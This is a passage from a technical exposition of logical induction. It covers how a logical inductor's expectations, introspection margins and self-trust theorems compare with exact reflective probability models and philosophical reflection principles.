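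This requires defining what the inductor expects an uncertain quantity to be. Garrabrant and colleagues represent such a quantity by a formula that PA can prove is true of exactly one number between 0 and 1. One example is the fraction of 7s among the first trillion digits of π, which has a definite value but is uncertain to a reasoner that hasn't calculated it.

The obvious way to calculate the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 can give a result above 1. This method divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, multiplies the lower end of each interval by the probability that X is in it, and adds up the results. An inductor that hasn't yet learned that X has only one value can give high probabilities to several intervals at once. If it gives probability 0.9 to X being between 0.5 and 0.75 and also 0.9 to X being above 0.75, the sum is at least 0.45 + 0.675 = 1.125.

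Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by asking how likely X is to exceed each of a series of values:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n('X > 0') + P_n('X > 1/n') + ... + P_n('X > (n−1)/n')].

Each of the n probabilities is between 0 and 1, so their average is too. On day 4, the inductor might give probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 to X being above 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Its expectation for X is then 2.4/4 = 0.6. The precision increases by one step a day, a choice Garrabrant and colleagues describe as fairly arbitrary.

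A sentence's price is itself an uncertain quantity in this sense, because PA can prove that the pricing program outputs exactly one number for it. Two more theorems follow. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n('P_n('φ_n')') → 0,

and for any efficiently computable sequence of uncertain quantities X_n,

E_n(X_n) − E_n('E_n('X_n')') → 0.

The inductor's estimate of its own current price for a sentence approaches the actual price, and its estimate of its own current expectation approaches the actual expectation. The proofs use the fact that, in every consistent world, the quantity "today's price of φ_n" equals the pricing program's output, so the difference between them is zero. A version of Affine Provability Induction for expectations then implies that the inductor's estimate of this difference approaches zero.

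Neither statement needs a margin. If the price of L_n moves from 0.7999 to 0.8001, the truth value of "my price is below 0.8" flips, but a good estimate of the price only has to move by 0.0002. So the inductor's estimate of the price of L_n approaches 0.8, even though its probability that the price is below 0.8 doesn't approach 0 or 1.

The two expectation theorems resemble the weaker standard of being right about one's own probabilities only on average. That standard allowed a reasoner to give L probability 0.4 while being certain that this probability was either 0.1 or 0.6. The expectation theorems alone don't rule this out, but Introspection does. If an inductor's prices stayed at about 0.4, it would have to become nearly certain that they were between 0.39 and 0.41.

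### Whether the margin is a defect

The margin is permanent, unlike the error, and the liar sentence L_n shows that no better theorem could remove it. Suppose Introspection held with an error but no margin. Whenever the price of L_n was below 0.8, the price of "P_n('L_n') < 0.8" would have to be close to 1. The two sentences are provably equivalent, so by Affine Provability Induction the difference between their prices shrinks to zero. The price of L_n would therefore also be close to 1, which contradicts its being below 0.8. If the price of L_n were instead 0.8 or more, the same reasoning would make it close to 0. Once the error and the difference between the two prices add up to less than 0.2, no price for L_n is possible.

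So the error can't replace the margin. The exact model has no error, but its open intervals are a kind of margin. Self-reference makes a margin necessary for any reasoner of this kind, however powerful. The error comes from having to learn with limited resources.

A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem leads to the same conclusion. By the ordinary theorem, if a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it already proves φ. Now suppose a system that can reason about its own probabilities proves "if φ has probability at least 0.8, then φ". We can try to copy the usual proof, starting with a sentence M equivalent to "if M has probability at least 0.9, then φ".

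The system can prove φ as follows. Suppose M has probability at least 0.9. If the system can introspect without any slack, it then assigns probability close to 1 to the claim that M has probability at least 0.9. M and that claim together imply φ, so φ has probability at least about 0.9. That is above 0.8, so φ is true. This proves that if M has probability at least 0.9, then φ, which is M itself. Since the system has proved M, it can conclude that M has probability at least 0.9, and therefore that φ is true.

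If the introspection rule has a slack of 0.01, then from the assumption that M has probability at least 0.9, the system can conclude only that it is almost certain that M has probability at least 0.89, which isn't enough to use M. Starting from 0.91 makes the argument work, but it proves only that φ is true if M has probability at least 0.91. M is the stronger statement that φ is true if M has probability at least 0.9, so the system hasn't proved M and the derivation stops. Any positive slack has this effect.

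The derivation has to fail somewhere. Let φ be 0 = 1. A system that knows its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1 can refute the claim that 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.8. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.8, then 0 = 1", because a conditional is true when its first half is false. Without slack, the derivation would use this conditional to prove 0 = 1.

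This argument shows that the need for a margin isn't limited to markets or to one awkward sentence. But it concerns rules that a system can prove about itself, while Introspection is a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove about the inductor from outside. The argument therefore doesn't show that a logical inductor can safely adopt Introspection as a principle of its own.

The complaint is still partly right, because the margin also applies where exact self-knowledge would cause no paradox. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict certain very distant digits of π, the prices of the claims that these digits are 7s approach 0.1. The inductor may remain unsure indefinitely whether today's price for such a claim is below 0.1, if the price stays closer to 0.1 than any margin an efficient program can write down. Knowing the answer would not lead to a contradiction, since the digits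 don't depend on the inductor's prices. The exact model has the same gap. If its probability for an ordinary sentence is exactly 0.1, the reflection principle doesn't require it to know that this probability isn't slightly less. Campbell-Moore's uncomputable staged construction avoids this gap, because its reasoner knows definite probabilities exactly.

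## How far a logical inductor trusts its later probabilities

A logical inductor changes its probabilities every day. If it expects to give a sentence a high probability after more computation, it needs a good reason for giving that sentence a low probability now. The exact model is a single probability assignment with no earlier or later versions, so it has no later beliefs to trust.

When the later change comes from ordinary evidence, the laws of probability require today's probability to equal the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a murder suspect, Miss Scarlet. Suppose a detective will learn tomorrow whether a fingerprint is Scarlet's. The detective thinks there is a 40% chance that it is, and would then be 90% sure of Scarlet's guilt, compared with 20% otherwise. Today's probability of guilt must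 therefore be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

This argument assumes a coherent reasoner that changes its mind only by learning new facts. A logical inductor also changes its mind by thinking longer, and its prices on a given day may be incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore need separate proofs. Their four theorems about an inductor's later prices all build on same-day introspection.

### Choosing the later day

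A deferral function f maps each day n to a later day f(n), and some program must compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).

The function f(n) = n + 1 pairs each day with the next. The function f(n) = 2^n pairs day 10 with day 1,024 and day 20 with day 1,048,576. Functions that grow far faster than 2^n also qualify, as long as computing f(n) doesn't take vastly more than f(n) steps. A function does not qualify if it equals n + 1 or n + 2 depending on the result of a 2^n-step calculation with no shortcut.

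The proofs need the second condition because they examine the nth sentence on day f(n). On each day m, an efficient program must be able to tell which sentence, if any, is due. Since f(n) is greater than n, the program only has to try values of n below m, and it can abandon each attempt once f has used up the time it is allowed for the answer m. The schedule is then an efficiently computable sequence too, so the same-day theorems apply to it. (This is simplest when f never picks the same day twice, as in both examples.)

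### No predictable change of mind

The theorem called Expected Future Expectations covers any deferral function f and any efficiently computable sequence of uncertain quantities X_n between 0 and 1. Writing E_f(n) for the inductor's expectation on day f(n), we have

E_n(X_n) − E_n('E_f(n)('X_n')') → 0.

In words, what the inductor expects X_n to be approaches what it expects to expect on day f(n).

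The proof starts on the later day, f(n). By then, the inductor accurately estimates its own current expectation, so X_n and "the expectation for X_n on day f(n)" have almost the same expected value. The Expectation Preemptive Learning theorem implies that if the gap between two such expected values is reliably close to zero on some later day, it is already close to zero on day n.

A trader would profit if this were false. Suppose that on infinitely many days X_n is 5 cents cheaper than the other quantity, but the two prices always meet later. The trader buys X_n, sells the other quantity, and reverses both trades when the prices meet. It then holds no shares and has gained 5 cents in every world, even if nobody ever learns the value of X_n.

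The number f(n) may be too long to write down in time polynomial in n, so the day-n sentence contains the program for f and the input n instead. Because PA can prove that the program outputs f(n), this substitution makes no difference in any consistent world.

For sentences, the result is No Expected Net Update:

P_n(φ_n) − E_n('P_f(n)('φ_n')') → 0.

The proof is nearly the same. We treat a sentence as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, and the inductor's expectation for that quantity approaches the probability it assigns to the sentence.

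Prices can still change a great deal. Let φ_n be the claim that a slow program outputs 1 on input n, and suppose its price on day n is 0.3. The inductor might assign a 25% chance to the price being 0.96 on day f(n) and a 75% chance to its being 0.08. The expected later price is then 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3, as the theorem requires. In the long run, the theorem rules out a current price of 0.3 combined with an expected later price of, say, 0.6.

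### Trusting high prices and low prices separately

A logical inductor can satisfy No Expected Net Update exactly without trusting its later probabilities. Suppose it expects the later price of φ_n to be 0.96 with probability 0.25 and 0.08 with probability 0.75, but treats both prices as too extreme. Its probability for φ_n is 0.6 given the higher price and 0.2 given the lower one. Its current probability is therefore 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3, which equals its expected later price, 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.08.

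No Expected Net Update under Conditionals excludes this. It uses weights w_m between 0 and 1 that depend continuously on the prices up to day m:

E_n('X_n × w_f(n)') − E_n('E_f(n)('X_n') × w_f(n)') → 0.

Let the weight be 1 when the later price is near 0.96 and 0 when it is near 0.08. For the distrustful inductor, the first expectation is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the second is 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24. A recurring difference would contradict the theorem.

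On day f(n), traders can calculate the weight from that day's prices, and the proof multiplies both sides of the same-day introspection result by it. Running the pricing program gives a PA proof of the weight's value, so the weight can move inside the quoted expression without changing the expression's value in any consistent world. Preemptive learning then carries the result back to day n, as before. The weight has to be continuous for the same reason that trades do.

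The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Self-Trust applies this to high later prices. Let p_n be a threshold, and let I_n be the continuous threshold indicator for "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is above p_n", which rises from 0 at p_n to 1 at p_n + δ_n. Counting φ_n as 1 if true and 0 if false, the theorem is

E_n('φ_n × I_n') ≥ p_n × E_n('I_n') − ε_n,

where the error ε_n shrinks to zero.

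The inequality follows from the conditional theorem, which implies that the inductor's expectation for φ_n × I_n approaches its expectation for the later price times I_n. The later price times I_n is always at least p_n times I_n, because I_n is positive only when the later price is above p_n.

In the example of the slow program, let the threshold be 0.95 and the width 0.01. The indicator is 1 if the later price is 0.96 and 0 if it is 0.08, so its expected value is 0.25. Self-Trust then requires the inductor to give a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375 to φ_n being true and having the high later price. Dividing by 0.25 shows that the inductor's probability for φ_n, given that its later price will exceed 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even though its current price for φ_n is only 0.3.

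Because of that division, a given error weakens Self-Trust's guarantee more when the inductor considers the change of mind less likely. If the error is 0.01 and the inductor gives a later price above 0.95 a 25% chance, the bound on the conditional probability falls from 0.95 to (0.2375 − 0.01)/0.25 = 0.91, which is still useful. If the inductor gives such a price only a 1% chance, then with the same error the theorem requires only that 0.01 times the conditional probability be at least 0.0095 − 0.01. That number is negative, so any conditional probability satisfies the requirement.

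The threshold can also depend continuously on the day-n prices. If we set it 0.1 above the current price of φ_n, the theorem implies that learning that the price will later rise by more than 0.1 should raise the inductor's probability for φ_n by at least about 0.1, provided the inductor assigns such a rise a reasonable probability.

### A sentence that refutes its later price

The liar sentence about tomorrow's probability was a case where a reasoner shouldn't defer to its later self. With day f(n) in place of tomorrow, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Z_n for each day n such that PA proves

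Z_n ↔ P_f(n)('Z_n') < 0.5.

As with the same-day liars, the price of Z_n on day f(n) approaches 0.5. By preemptive learning, so does its price on day n.

Suppose that on day n we ask how likely Z_n is, given that its later price will be at least 0.5. PA refutes the conjunction "Z_n is true and its later price is at least 0.5", because Z_n is false at any such price. An efficient program can list these conjunctions for every n, so the inductor learns to give them prices near 0. The condition is equivalent to the negation of Z_n and has a price near 0.5. Dividing the conjunction's price by the condition's price gives a conditional probability of about 0.

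A version of Self-Trust with a sharp threshold would be false, because it would require the refutable conjunction to have a probability of at least about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The continuous indicator avoids this. With a threshold of 0.5 and a width of 0.01, the indicator is positive only when the later price is above 0.5, which makes Z_n false, so Z_n times the indicator is 0 in every consistent world. Self-Trust then holds only if the inductor expects the indicator to be close to 0. It does, because the later price ends up closer to 0.5 than any margin an efficient program can compute. If the later price is 0.5000001, for instance, the indicator is only 0.00001, whereas a sharp indicator would be 1.

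The answer is very different if we lower the threshold to 0.49 and use a width of 0.005. The inductor is nearly certain that the later price will be above 0.495, so the indicator is almost certainly 1, and the inductor learns almost nothing from it. Its probability for Z_n stays at about 0.5, above the 0.49 that Self-Trust requires. So the inductor trusts the later price when it knows that price only approximately, but stops trusting it once it learns which side of 0.5 the price is on.

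This doesn't mean that the day-n inductor has found a mistake in its later reasoning, because the question on day n included information that the later inductor lacks, namely which side of 0.5 the later price falls on. On day f(n), the inductor also gives a price near 0 to the conjunction of Z_n and its own price being at least 0.5. If it could learn which side of 0.5 its price fell on, it would draw the same conclusion.

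### Van Fraassen's principle and justified self-doubt

Van Fraassen's reflection principle is usually stated with exact values instead of thresholds. If Cr₀ is a person's current probability and Cr₁ a later one, the principle is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

The reflection principle implies that the current probability of A equals its expected later probability, which the No Expected Net Update theorem shows for logical inductors in the long run. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, notes that the later probability will often have probability 0 of taking any particular exact value, so one can't condition on that value. Spohn credits Brian Skyrms with the solution, which is to condition on the later probability lying in an interval. The current conditional probability of A should then lie in that interval too.

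A logical inductor satisfies a version of the interval principle with soft edges. If the weight in the conditional theorem is a soft-edged indicator for the later price being between a and b, the inductor's probability for φ_n given that weight must be between a and b, up to a small error, provided its expectation for the indicator doesn't shrink to zero. With sharp edges, Z_n violates the principle for the interval from 0.5 to 1, since the conditional probability is 0. Spohn's principle avoids this problem because it covers only empirical matters outside the reasoner's mind. Spohn considers the epistemology of the formal sciences a very different topic, and the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues belong to that topic.

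Even for empirical matters, reflection has well-known exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that many of them resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgment. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects several. In David Christensen's example, you know that you will take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% sure now that you will be able to fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti but know that you will forget this and later assign a probability of only 10% to having eaten it.

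Briggs's remedy is to restrict the principle. It applies if you are certain that you will conditionalize on true evidence, meaning that your new probabilities will be your old ones given what you have learned. Otherwise you should subtract a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D_r,

where D_r is the amount by which you expect r to overstate the support that your evidence gives A. For example, you are 90% sure that a persuasive magician named Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that you will completely believe whatever Persi reports. If you learn that you will later be certain of heads, your probability now should be 0.95, because there is a 90% chance that Persi knows and half of the remaining 10% will be lucky guesses. The correction is 0.05.

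A bookmaker can profit from someone who violates reflection. Briggs argues that this vulnerability reveals self-doubt, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent, and that self-doubt is different from actual incoherence. There is nothing wrong with self-doubt in a person who may well be drugged or forgetful.

A logical inductor has much less room for this kind of lapse. Suppose that, for some efficiently computable sequence of sentences, today's prices were near 0 and the inductor could foresee later prices near 0.99, like someone about to take the drug. A trader could repeatedly buy today and sell later, so such lapses can't recur forever. The theorems follow from the fact that no efficient trader can exploit the market, so the inductor doesn't need Briggs's certainty about how it will update.

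Z_n doesn't fit neatly into either of Briggs's categories. Nobody who knows their own current probabilities exactly can meet the conditions of Briggs's restricted principle for a sentence like Z_n. If you were certain that you would conditionalize on true evidence, you would know what your later probability for the sentence would be given any possible evidence, because it would equal your current probability conditional on that evidence. If that value were below 0.5, the sentence would be true and the value would have to be 1, and if it were 0.5 or more, the sentence would be false and the value would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory. The restricted principle therefore doesn't apply to Z_n, so Z_n isn't a case where following it leads to bad results.

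The corrected formula does apply, and it explains the effect of the soft threshold. The correction is about 0.5 when the later price is just above 0.5, because Z_n is then false, and about −0.5 when the price is just below 0.5, because Z_n is then true. If the two cases are equally likely, the corrections cancel and leave a probability of 0.5. Briggs notes that expected errors can cancel this way in general. But the corrections for Z_n are large even though no drug or memory lapse is involved, so "self-doubt" seems the wrong word for them.

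The encyclopedia article *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a closely related idea, the anti-expert, who believes a claim exactly when it is false. A consistent person with perfect knowledge of their own beliefs can't think that they are an anti-expert now, but they can think that their later self will be one. A logical inductor must expect something similar of its later self in the case of Z_n, because every possible later price is on the wrong side of 0.5.

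### Trust without certainty about oneself

Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, starts from a different problem with reflection. Using a theorem of Dov Samet's, Dorst argues that reflection rules out reasonable uncertainty about what one's own probabilities should be. For example, Mil, an engineer, gives a plane a 0.7 probability of being safe. She isn't sure that the evidence supports this number, because her colleague Lois says 0.5 and her colleague Hiedi says 0.9. If Mil learns that 0.7 was exactly right, she also learns that Hiedi was wrong. Her respect for Hiedi had helped raise her estimate, so she should now lower it to 0.6, whereas reflection would keep it at 0.7.

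If Mil learns only that the right figure is at least 0.7, she can rule out Lois's view but not Hiedi's, so she ends up somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. This is the pattern behind a principle that Dorst calls Naive Trust:

P(p | P'(p) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Here P' is the probability supported by evidence at least as good as one's own. The full Trust principle requires the same to hold when any further assumption q is added to both P and P'.

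Self-Trust most resembles Naive Trust. Under both, a reasoner who learns that a better-informed probability is above some threshold must have at least that much confidence itself, and neither requires the reasoner to know its own probabilities exactly. Self-Trust also partly resembles full Trust. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a fixed sentence q gives prices that form a logical inductor for PA with q as an extra axiom, so Self-Trust also holds for the conditional prices. But this covers only a fixed q or a growing list of assumptions, while full Trust allows any q on any occasion.

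A logical inductor is also less uncertain about itself than Mil, who can't tell whether her probability should be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The inductor eventually estimates its current prices to within a tiny margin, so the conditional theorem can include both an upper and a lower limit. Mil's case shows that such a result fails for a less self-aware reasoner, since she would lower her probability to 0.6 if she learned that the right figure is between 0.7 and 0.8.

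Apart from its errors, Self-Trust is weaker than Dorst's principle mainly because its threshold is soft. Dorst's principle excludes what Dorst calls Self-Effacing Evidence, where a reasoner is certain that a claim is true if and only if the evidence makes it less than 50% likely. Dorst's example is a glimpse of the hand of an unmarked clock, and Dorst concludes that the puzzling description of the case is mistaken. The case of Z_n has almost the same form, but we can't dismiss its description as mistaken, because PA proves it.

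A reasoner that expects to stay coherent cannot satisfy Naive Trust for Z_n. If the later price of Z_n is at least 0.5, Z_n is false, so Naive Trust fails unless the reasoner is certain that the later price will be below 0.5. In that case it is also certain of Z_n, and so gives the negation of Z_n probability 0. But because it expects to stay coherent, it expects the negation's later price to be above 0.5, and Naive Trust then requires it to give the negation a probability of at least 0.5 now. In this respect, Self-Trust is no weaker than it has to be.

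Dorst also proves that Trust holds exactly when a reasoner should always prefer to let the evidence guide its decisions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a general account of deference, in which deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own.

For simple bets, the conditional theorem gives a logical inductor something similar. Suppose it can buy a share in the slow-program sentence for 50 cents, either today or on day f(n). The sentence is 30% likely, so buying today has an expected loss of 20 cents. Suppose it waits instead, and buys only if its own price for the sentence is 0.96 on day f(n). It then has a 25% chance of buying a share with an expected value of 96 cents, so its expected gain is 0.25 × 46 = 11.5 cents. With Z_n, however, buying whenever the later price is at least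 0.5 would lose 50 cents on every purchase. A rule that scales the purchase by a continuous indicator would buy almost nothing.

### What the inductor may conclude

A logical inductor can treat a high later price as strong evidence for a sentence, even one it currently considers unlikely. This self-trust is agreement between earlier and later beliefs, and it does not show that the later prices are close to the truth. The four proofs rely on accurate same-day introspection and on traders that profit from predictable price changes. They do not depend on whether φ_n is true, and they apply even to sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. Evidence that the later beliefs are accurate has to come from other results, such as the theorem that prices for efficiently listed theorems approach $1.

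For example, the inductor may price the claim that a distant, unpredictable digit of π is a 7 at about 0.1 on both day n and day f(n). It is right to trust its later price, even though the digit may turn out to be a 7.

Like Introspection, the theorems cover only questions that an efficient program can list, and they do not bound the error for a single question on a single day.

Self-Trust is different from a belief that the whole method is sound. The probabilities a logical inductor assigns to statements about PA show how large this difference can be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function g, however fast it grows, the inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most g(n) symbols. But the probability it assigns to the statement that PA is consistent never approaches 1, because PA cannot prove that statement.

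Garrabrant and colleagues stress that trusting PA is different from trusting oneself, and they call their kind of self-trust a subtle subject that deserves its own paper. Each of their self-trust theorems concerns one list of questions and one deferral function at a time. The theorems don't show that the inductor believes, as a single general statement, that its later prices deserve trust. They also don't cover a successor that calculates its prices differently, since they compare earlier and later prices from the same program.

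## Whether the bounded reasoner ends up at the exact model

No logical inductor turns into an exact model, even if it runs forever, although both approaches give the liar probability 0.5, at least in the long run, and a logical inductor's errors about its own prices shrink to zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.5, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining at least 10 cents each time. We write P_∞(φ) for the limit. These limits form a coherent assignment, like the one in the 2013 theorem. The remaining question is whether P_∞ also satisfies the exact reflection principle, which requires that whenever P_∞(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers, P_∞ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

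### What the limit is certain of

P_∞ gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and to no other sentence. The second half follows from the Non-Dogmatism theorem, by which P_∞(φ) is above 0 unless PA refutes φ, and below 1 unless PA proves φ.

To see why, suppose PA doesn't refute φ, but the price of φ falls towards 0. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Because PA doesn't refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the market. The same argument for the negation of φ shows that P_∞(φ) is below 1 unless PA proves φ.

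Non-Dogmatism doesn't restrict the prices on any single day. A logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, so every price could be 0 on day 23.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a program can list infinitely many sentences that are jointly consistent with the background theory, P_∞ gives positive probability to all of them being true at once. For example, an inductor that starts with only the rules of logic gives positive probability to all the standard axioms of set theory together, assuming they are consistent.

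### Why the limit fails exact reflection

P_∞ is definable in arithmetic. "a < P_∞('φ') < b" means that, for some rational numbers c and d with a < c < d < b, the price of φ stays between c and d from some day onwards. Suppose P_∞ satisfied the exact reflection principle for this definition.

1. Whenever P_∞(φ) lies strictly between a and b, P_∞ would give probability 1 to the claim that it does.
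2. By Non-Dogmatism, PA would prove that claim. PA would therefore prove every true rational bound on every limit.
3. A program could then compute P_∞(φ) to any accuracy, by listing the theorems of PA until it found one that placed P_∞(φ) in a narrow enough interval. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths about the whole numbers, the interval would be correct.
4. The program could also decide whether PA proves φ. It would search for a proof while computing P_∞(φ) more and more accurately. If φ is a theorem, the program would find a proof. If not, P_∞(φ) is below 1, and the program would eventually detect this.

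No program can decide provability in PA, so P_∞ does not satisfy the exact reflection principle. This result follows in a few steps from theorems in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper, though neither the paper nor the forum posts about the limit discussed below state it.

Step 3 is simpler if PA is sound, but it only needs PA to be consistent. If PA proved every true bound and also a false bound that missed the true value by a positive amount, two of its theorems would contradict each other. Adding axioms to PA doesn't help, because the argument applies to any consistent extension whose theorems a program can list.

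PA can compute the price of φ on any particular day, so P_∞ assigns probability 1 to the correct price for each day. But it may still be uncertain about the limit of those prices. The models that carry its weight agree about the price on every standard day, but some of them also contain nonstandard days, which come after all the standard ones, and the price on those days may be quite different.

### A liar about the limit

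The diagonal lemma gives a sentence U for which PA proves

U ↔ P_∞('U') < 0.5.

Unlike the liars L_n, U doesn't mention a day. If PA proved U, then P_∞(U) would be 1, which would make U false. If PA refuted U, then P_∞(U) would be 0, which would make U true. Since PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes U, so by Non-Dogmatism P_∞(U) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose P_∞(U) is 0.3. Exact reflection would then require P_∞ to assign probability 1 to the claim that P_∞('U') lies between 0.2 and 0.4. That claim implies U, so P_∞(U) would also have to be 1. A limit of 0.3 would therefore violate exact reflection, and P_∞ would be coherent but mistaken, like the reasoner that gave L probability 0.3.

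The same argument rules out every value except 0.5, but no theorem in the paper shows that the limit is 0.5. Paradox Resistance applies only to the dated liars, which the prover eventually proves or disproves. The prover never does either for U, so a trader who buys U at 30 cents may never be able to show a profit.

### The limit price of "0 = 0"

Exact reflection can fail without a liar sentence. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) considers an inductor with an extra rule that sets all prices to 0 forever if the prover's output ever becomes contradictory. PA is consistent, so the rule never changes a price, but PA can't prove this. It can prove that the limit price of "0 = 0" is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

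For this inductor, the claim "P_∞('0 = 0') > 0.5" is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove the claim, so P_∞ gives it a probability below 1. Exact reflection would require P_∞ to give it probability 1, because P_∞('0 = 0') is 1 and the claim is therefore true. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the limit probability of PA's consistency needn't be particularly high.

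The extra rule also affects U. If PA were inconsistent, every limit would be 0 and U would be true, so P_∞(U) is at least the probability P_∞ assigns to PA being inconsistent. If that probability were 0.6, P_∞(U) would be at least 0.6 and U would be false. Even if P_∞(U) were exactly 0.5, P_∞ would assign a probability below 1 to P_∞(U) lying between 0.49 and 0.51, because it assigns positive probability to P_∞(U) being 0.

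Garrabrant was looking for an inductor with two properties: PA proves that every limit exists, and for each φ, the inductor's day-n expectation for P_∞('φ') approaches its day-n price for φ. The inductor with the extra rule has the first property but not the second. Its price for "0 = 0" approaches 1, but its expectation for the limit of that price approaches only the probability it gives to PA being consistent.

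A commenter suggested that, in the hypothetical case of a contradiction, the prover could keep going instead of setting prices to 0. Each day it would add the alphabetically first sentence consistent with its earlier output. PA could then prove that the prices always come from a logical inductor over some consistent set of sentences, and therefore converge. The commenter also argued that the inductor would expect its current price to be close to the limit, but later marked this step as false and wrote that the construction seemed to be broken. The step assumed that PA could prove which days are late enough for the price to be near its limit, but convergence guarantees only that such a day exists.

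Later prices on specific days don't have this problem. For a fixed sentence φ, the prices on day n and day f(n) approach the same limit, so they eventually stay within any margin we choose of each other. A program can check whether this holds for a given n, so PA proves each true case, and the inductor learns the pattern. This still works if we condition the inductor on PA being consistent, or on its being inconsistent, because the conditional prices also form a logical inductor. The same commenter argued for a similar conclusion, that the consistency of PA doesn't affect what the inductor expects its later prices to be. What the inductor expects of the limit does depend on whether PA is consistent.

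Garrabrant's second property is weaker than exact reflection because it only requires the reasoner to be right about its limits on average. Non-Dogmatism doesn't rule out this property, because an average can be correct even if the reasoner is uncertain.

### An exact model that a program can approach

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes an assignment that, like P_∞, is the limit of a computable process, yet satisfies exact reflection for its own definition. Arising as such a limit therefore doesn't explain why P_∞ fails. The two assignments differ in Non-Dogmatism. P_∞ is certain only of theorems, whereas the exact assignment is certain of many true claims about its own values that the base theory can't prove.

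A program's successive guesses can therefore approach an exact model, but they do not form a logical inductor. As the guesses improve, the price of the negation of one of those true but unprovable bounds falls towards 0, and the trader from the proof of Non-Dogmatism keeps buying shares in it. The shares are worthless in the real world because the negation is false. But the prover never rules out the worlds in which it is true, and in those worlds the trader's gains have no limit. The logical induction criterion counts this as exploitation, even though the assignment's certainty was correct.

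The two approaches seem to differ most deeply in what justifies certainty. Exact reflection requires certainty about one's own probabilities because that certainty is accurate. The logical induction criterion allows certainty in the limit only where there is a proof. No assignment can meet both requirements for undated claims about an assignment defined in arithmetic.

A commenter on the same post wasn't worried that the base theory proves so little about the assignment. The commenter wrote that we can condition on explicit observations of the assignment, as long as it isn't certain of falsehoods about itself. Suppose we try this with P_∞. If P_∞(U) is 0.3, the claim that it lies between 0.2 and 0.4 is true, so PA, being sound, can't refute it, and P_∞ gives it positive probability. Conditioning on the claim produces another logical inductor, whose limit is certain of the claim and therefore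 of U. But the claim is about the old limit, not the new one, which gives U probability 1, so the new inductor has learned nothing about itself.

We also cannot be sure that we can condition on every true bound at once, because the version of Non-Dogmatism for infinite lists covers only lists that a program can produce. By the argument above, no program can list the true bounds on P_∞.

### A fixed assignment cannot be a logical inductor

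We could try using the limiting probabilities P_∞ as the prices on every day. If this constant sequence were a logical inductor, the introspection theorems might apply to it. But it isn't a computable market, and *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that it also fails for a separate reason.

A list of sentences can describe an infinite series of coin tosses, with one sentence for each possible outcome of the first toss, one for each possible outcome of the first two, and so on. In the language of PA, undecidable sentences can serve as the coins. Each day, a trader sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence in the list. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it never has more than $1 at risk.

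There are 2^m sentences about the first m tosses, and their prices add up to $1, so at least one of them costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 2^m shares, which are worth at least 2^m dollars in some world that is plausible on that day. The trader's possible gains therefore have no upper limit, and it exploits the market.

The argument applies to every constant assignment, including the 2013 exact model. So a logical inductor never becomes an exact model, and using an exact model's fixed prices every day doesn't produce a logical inductor.

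It is less clear that this counts against P_∞. The trader gets rich only in worlds to which P_∞ gives less and less weight, and it keeps selling its shares before they pay out. The post takes the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it. One is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive weight. The other is to require the trader's worth to grow to infinity and stay high, instead of rising briefly and falling back.

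A commenter sketched an argument that no constant assignment meets even the criterion that requires lasting growth. In the argument, a trader looks for a chain of longer and longer conjunctions, the nth with a probability of at most 2^(−n). The trader spends 2^(−n) dollars on each, which buys at least one share, and keeps all the shares. If all the conjunctions are true, the value of the trader's holdings grows without limit. Unpublished work reportedly describes another weaker criterion, which P_∞ does meet and which agrees with the original one for computable inductors.

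Whichever criterion is best, the theorems about introspection and self-trust concern sequences of prices that respond to traders day by day, and they don't automatically carry over to the limit of such a sequence.

### How definable a coherent probability can be

P_∞ and the exact assignment that a program can approach are equally hard to compute, since an oracle for the halting problem would be enough for either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* helps explain why both are this hard to compute.

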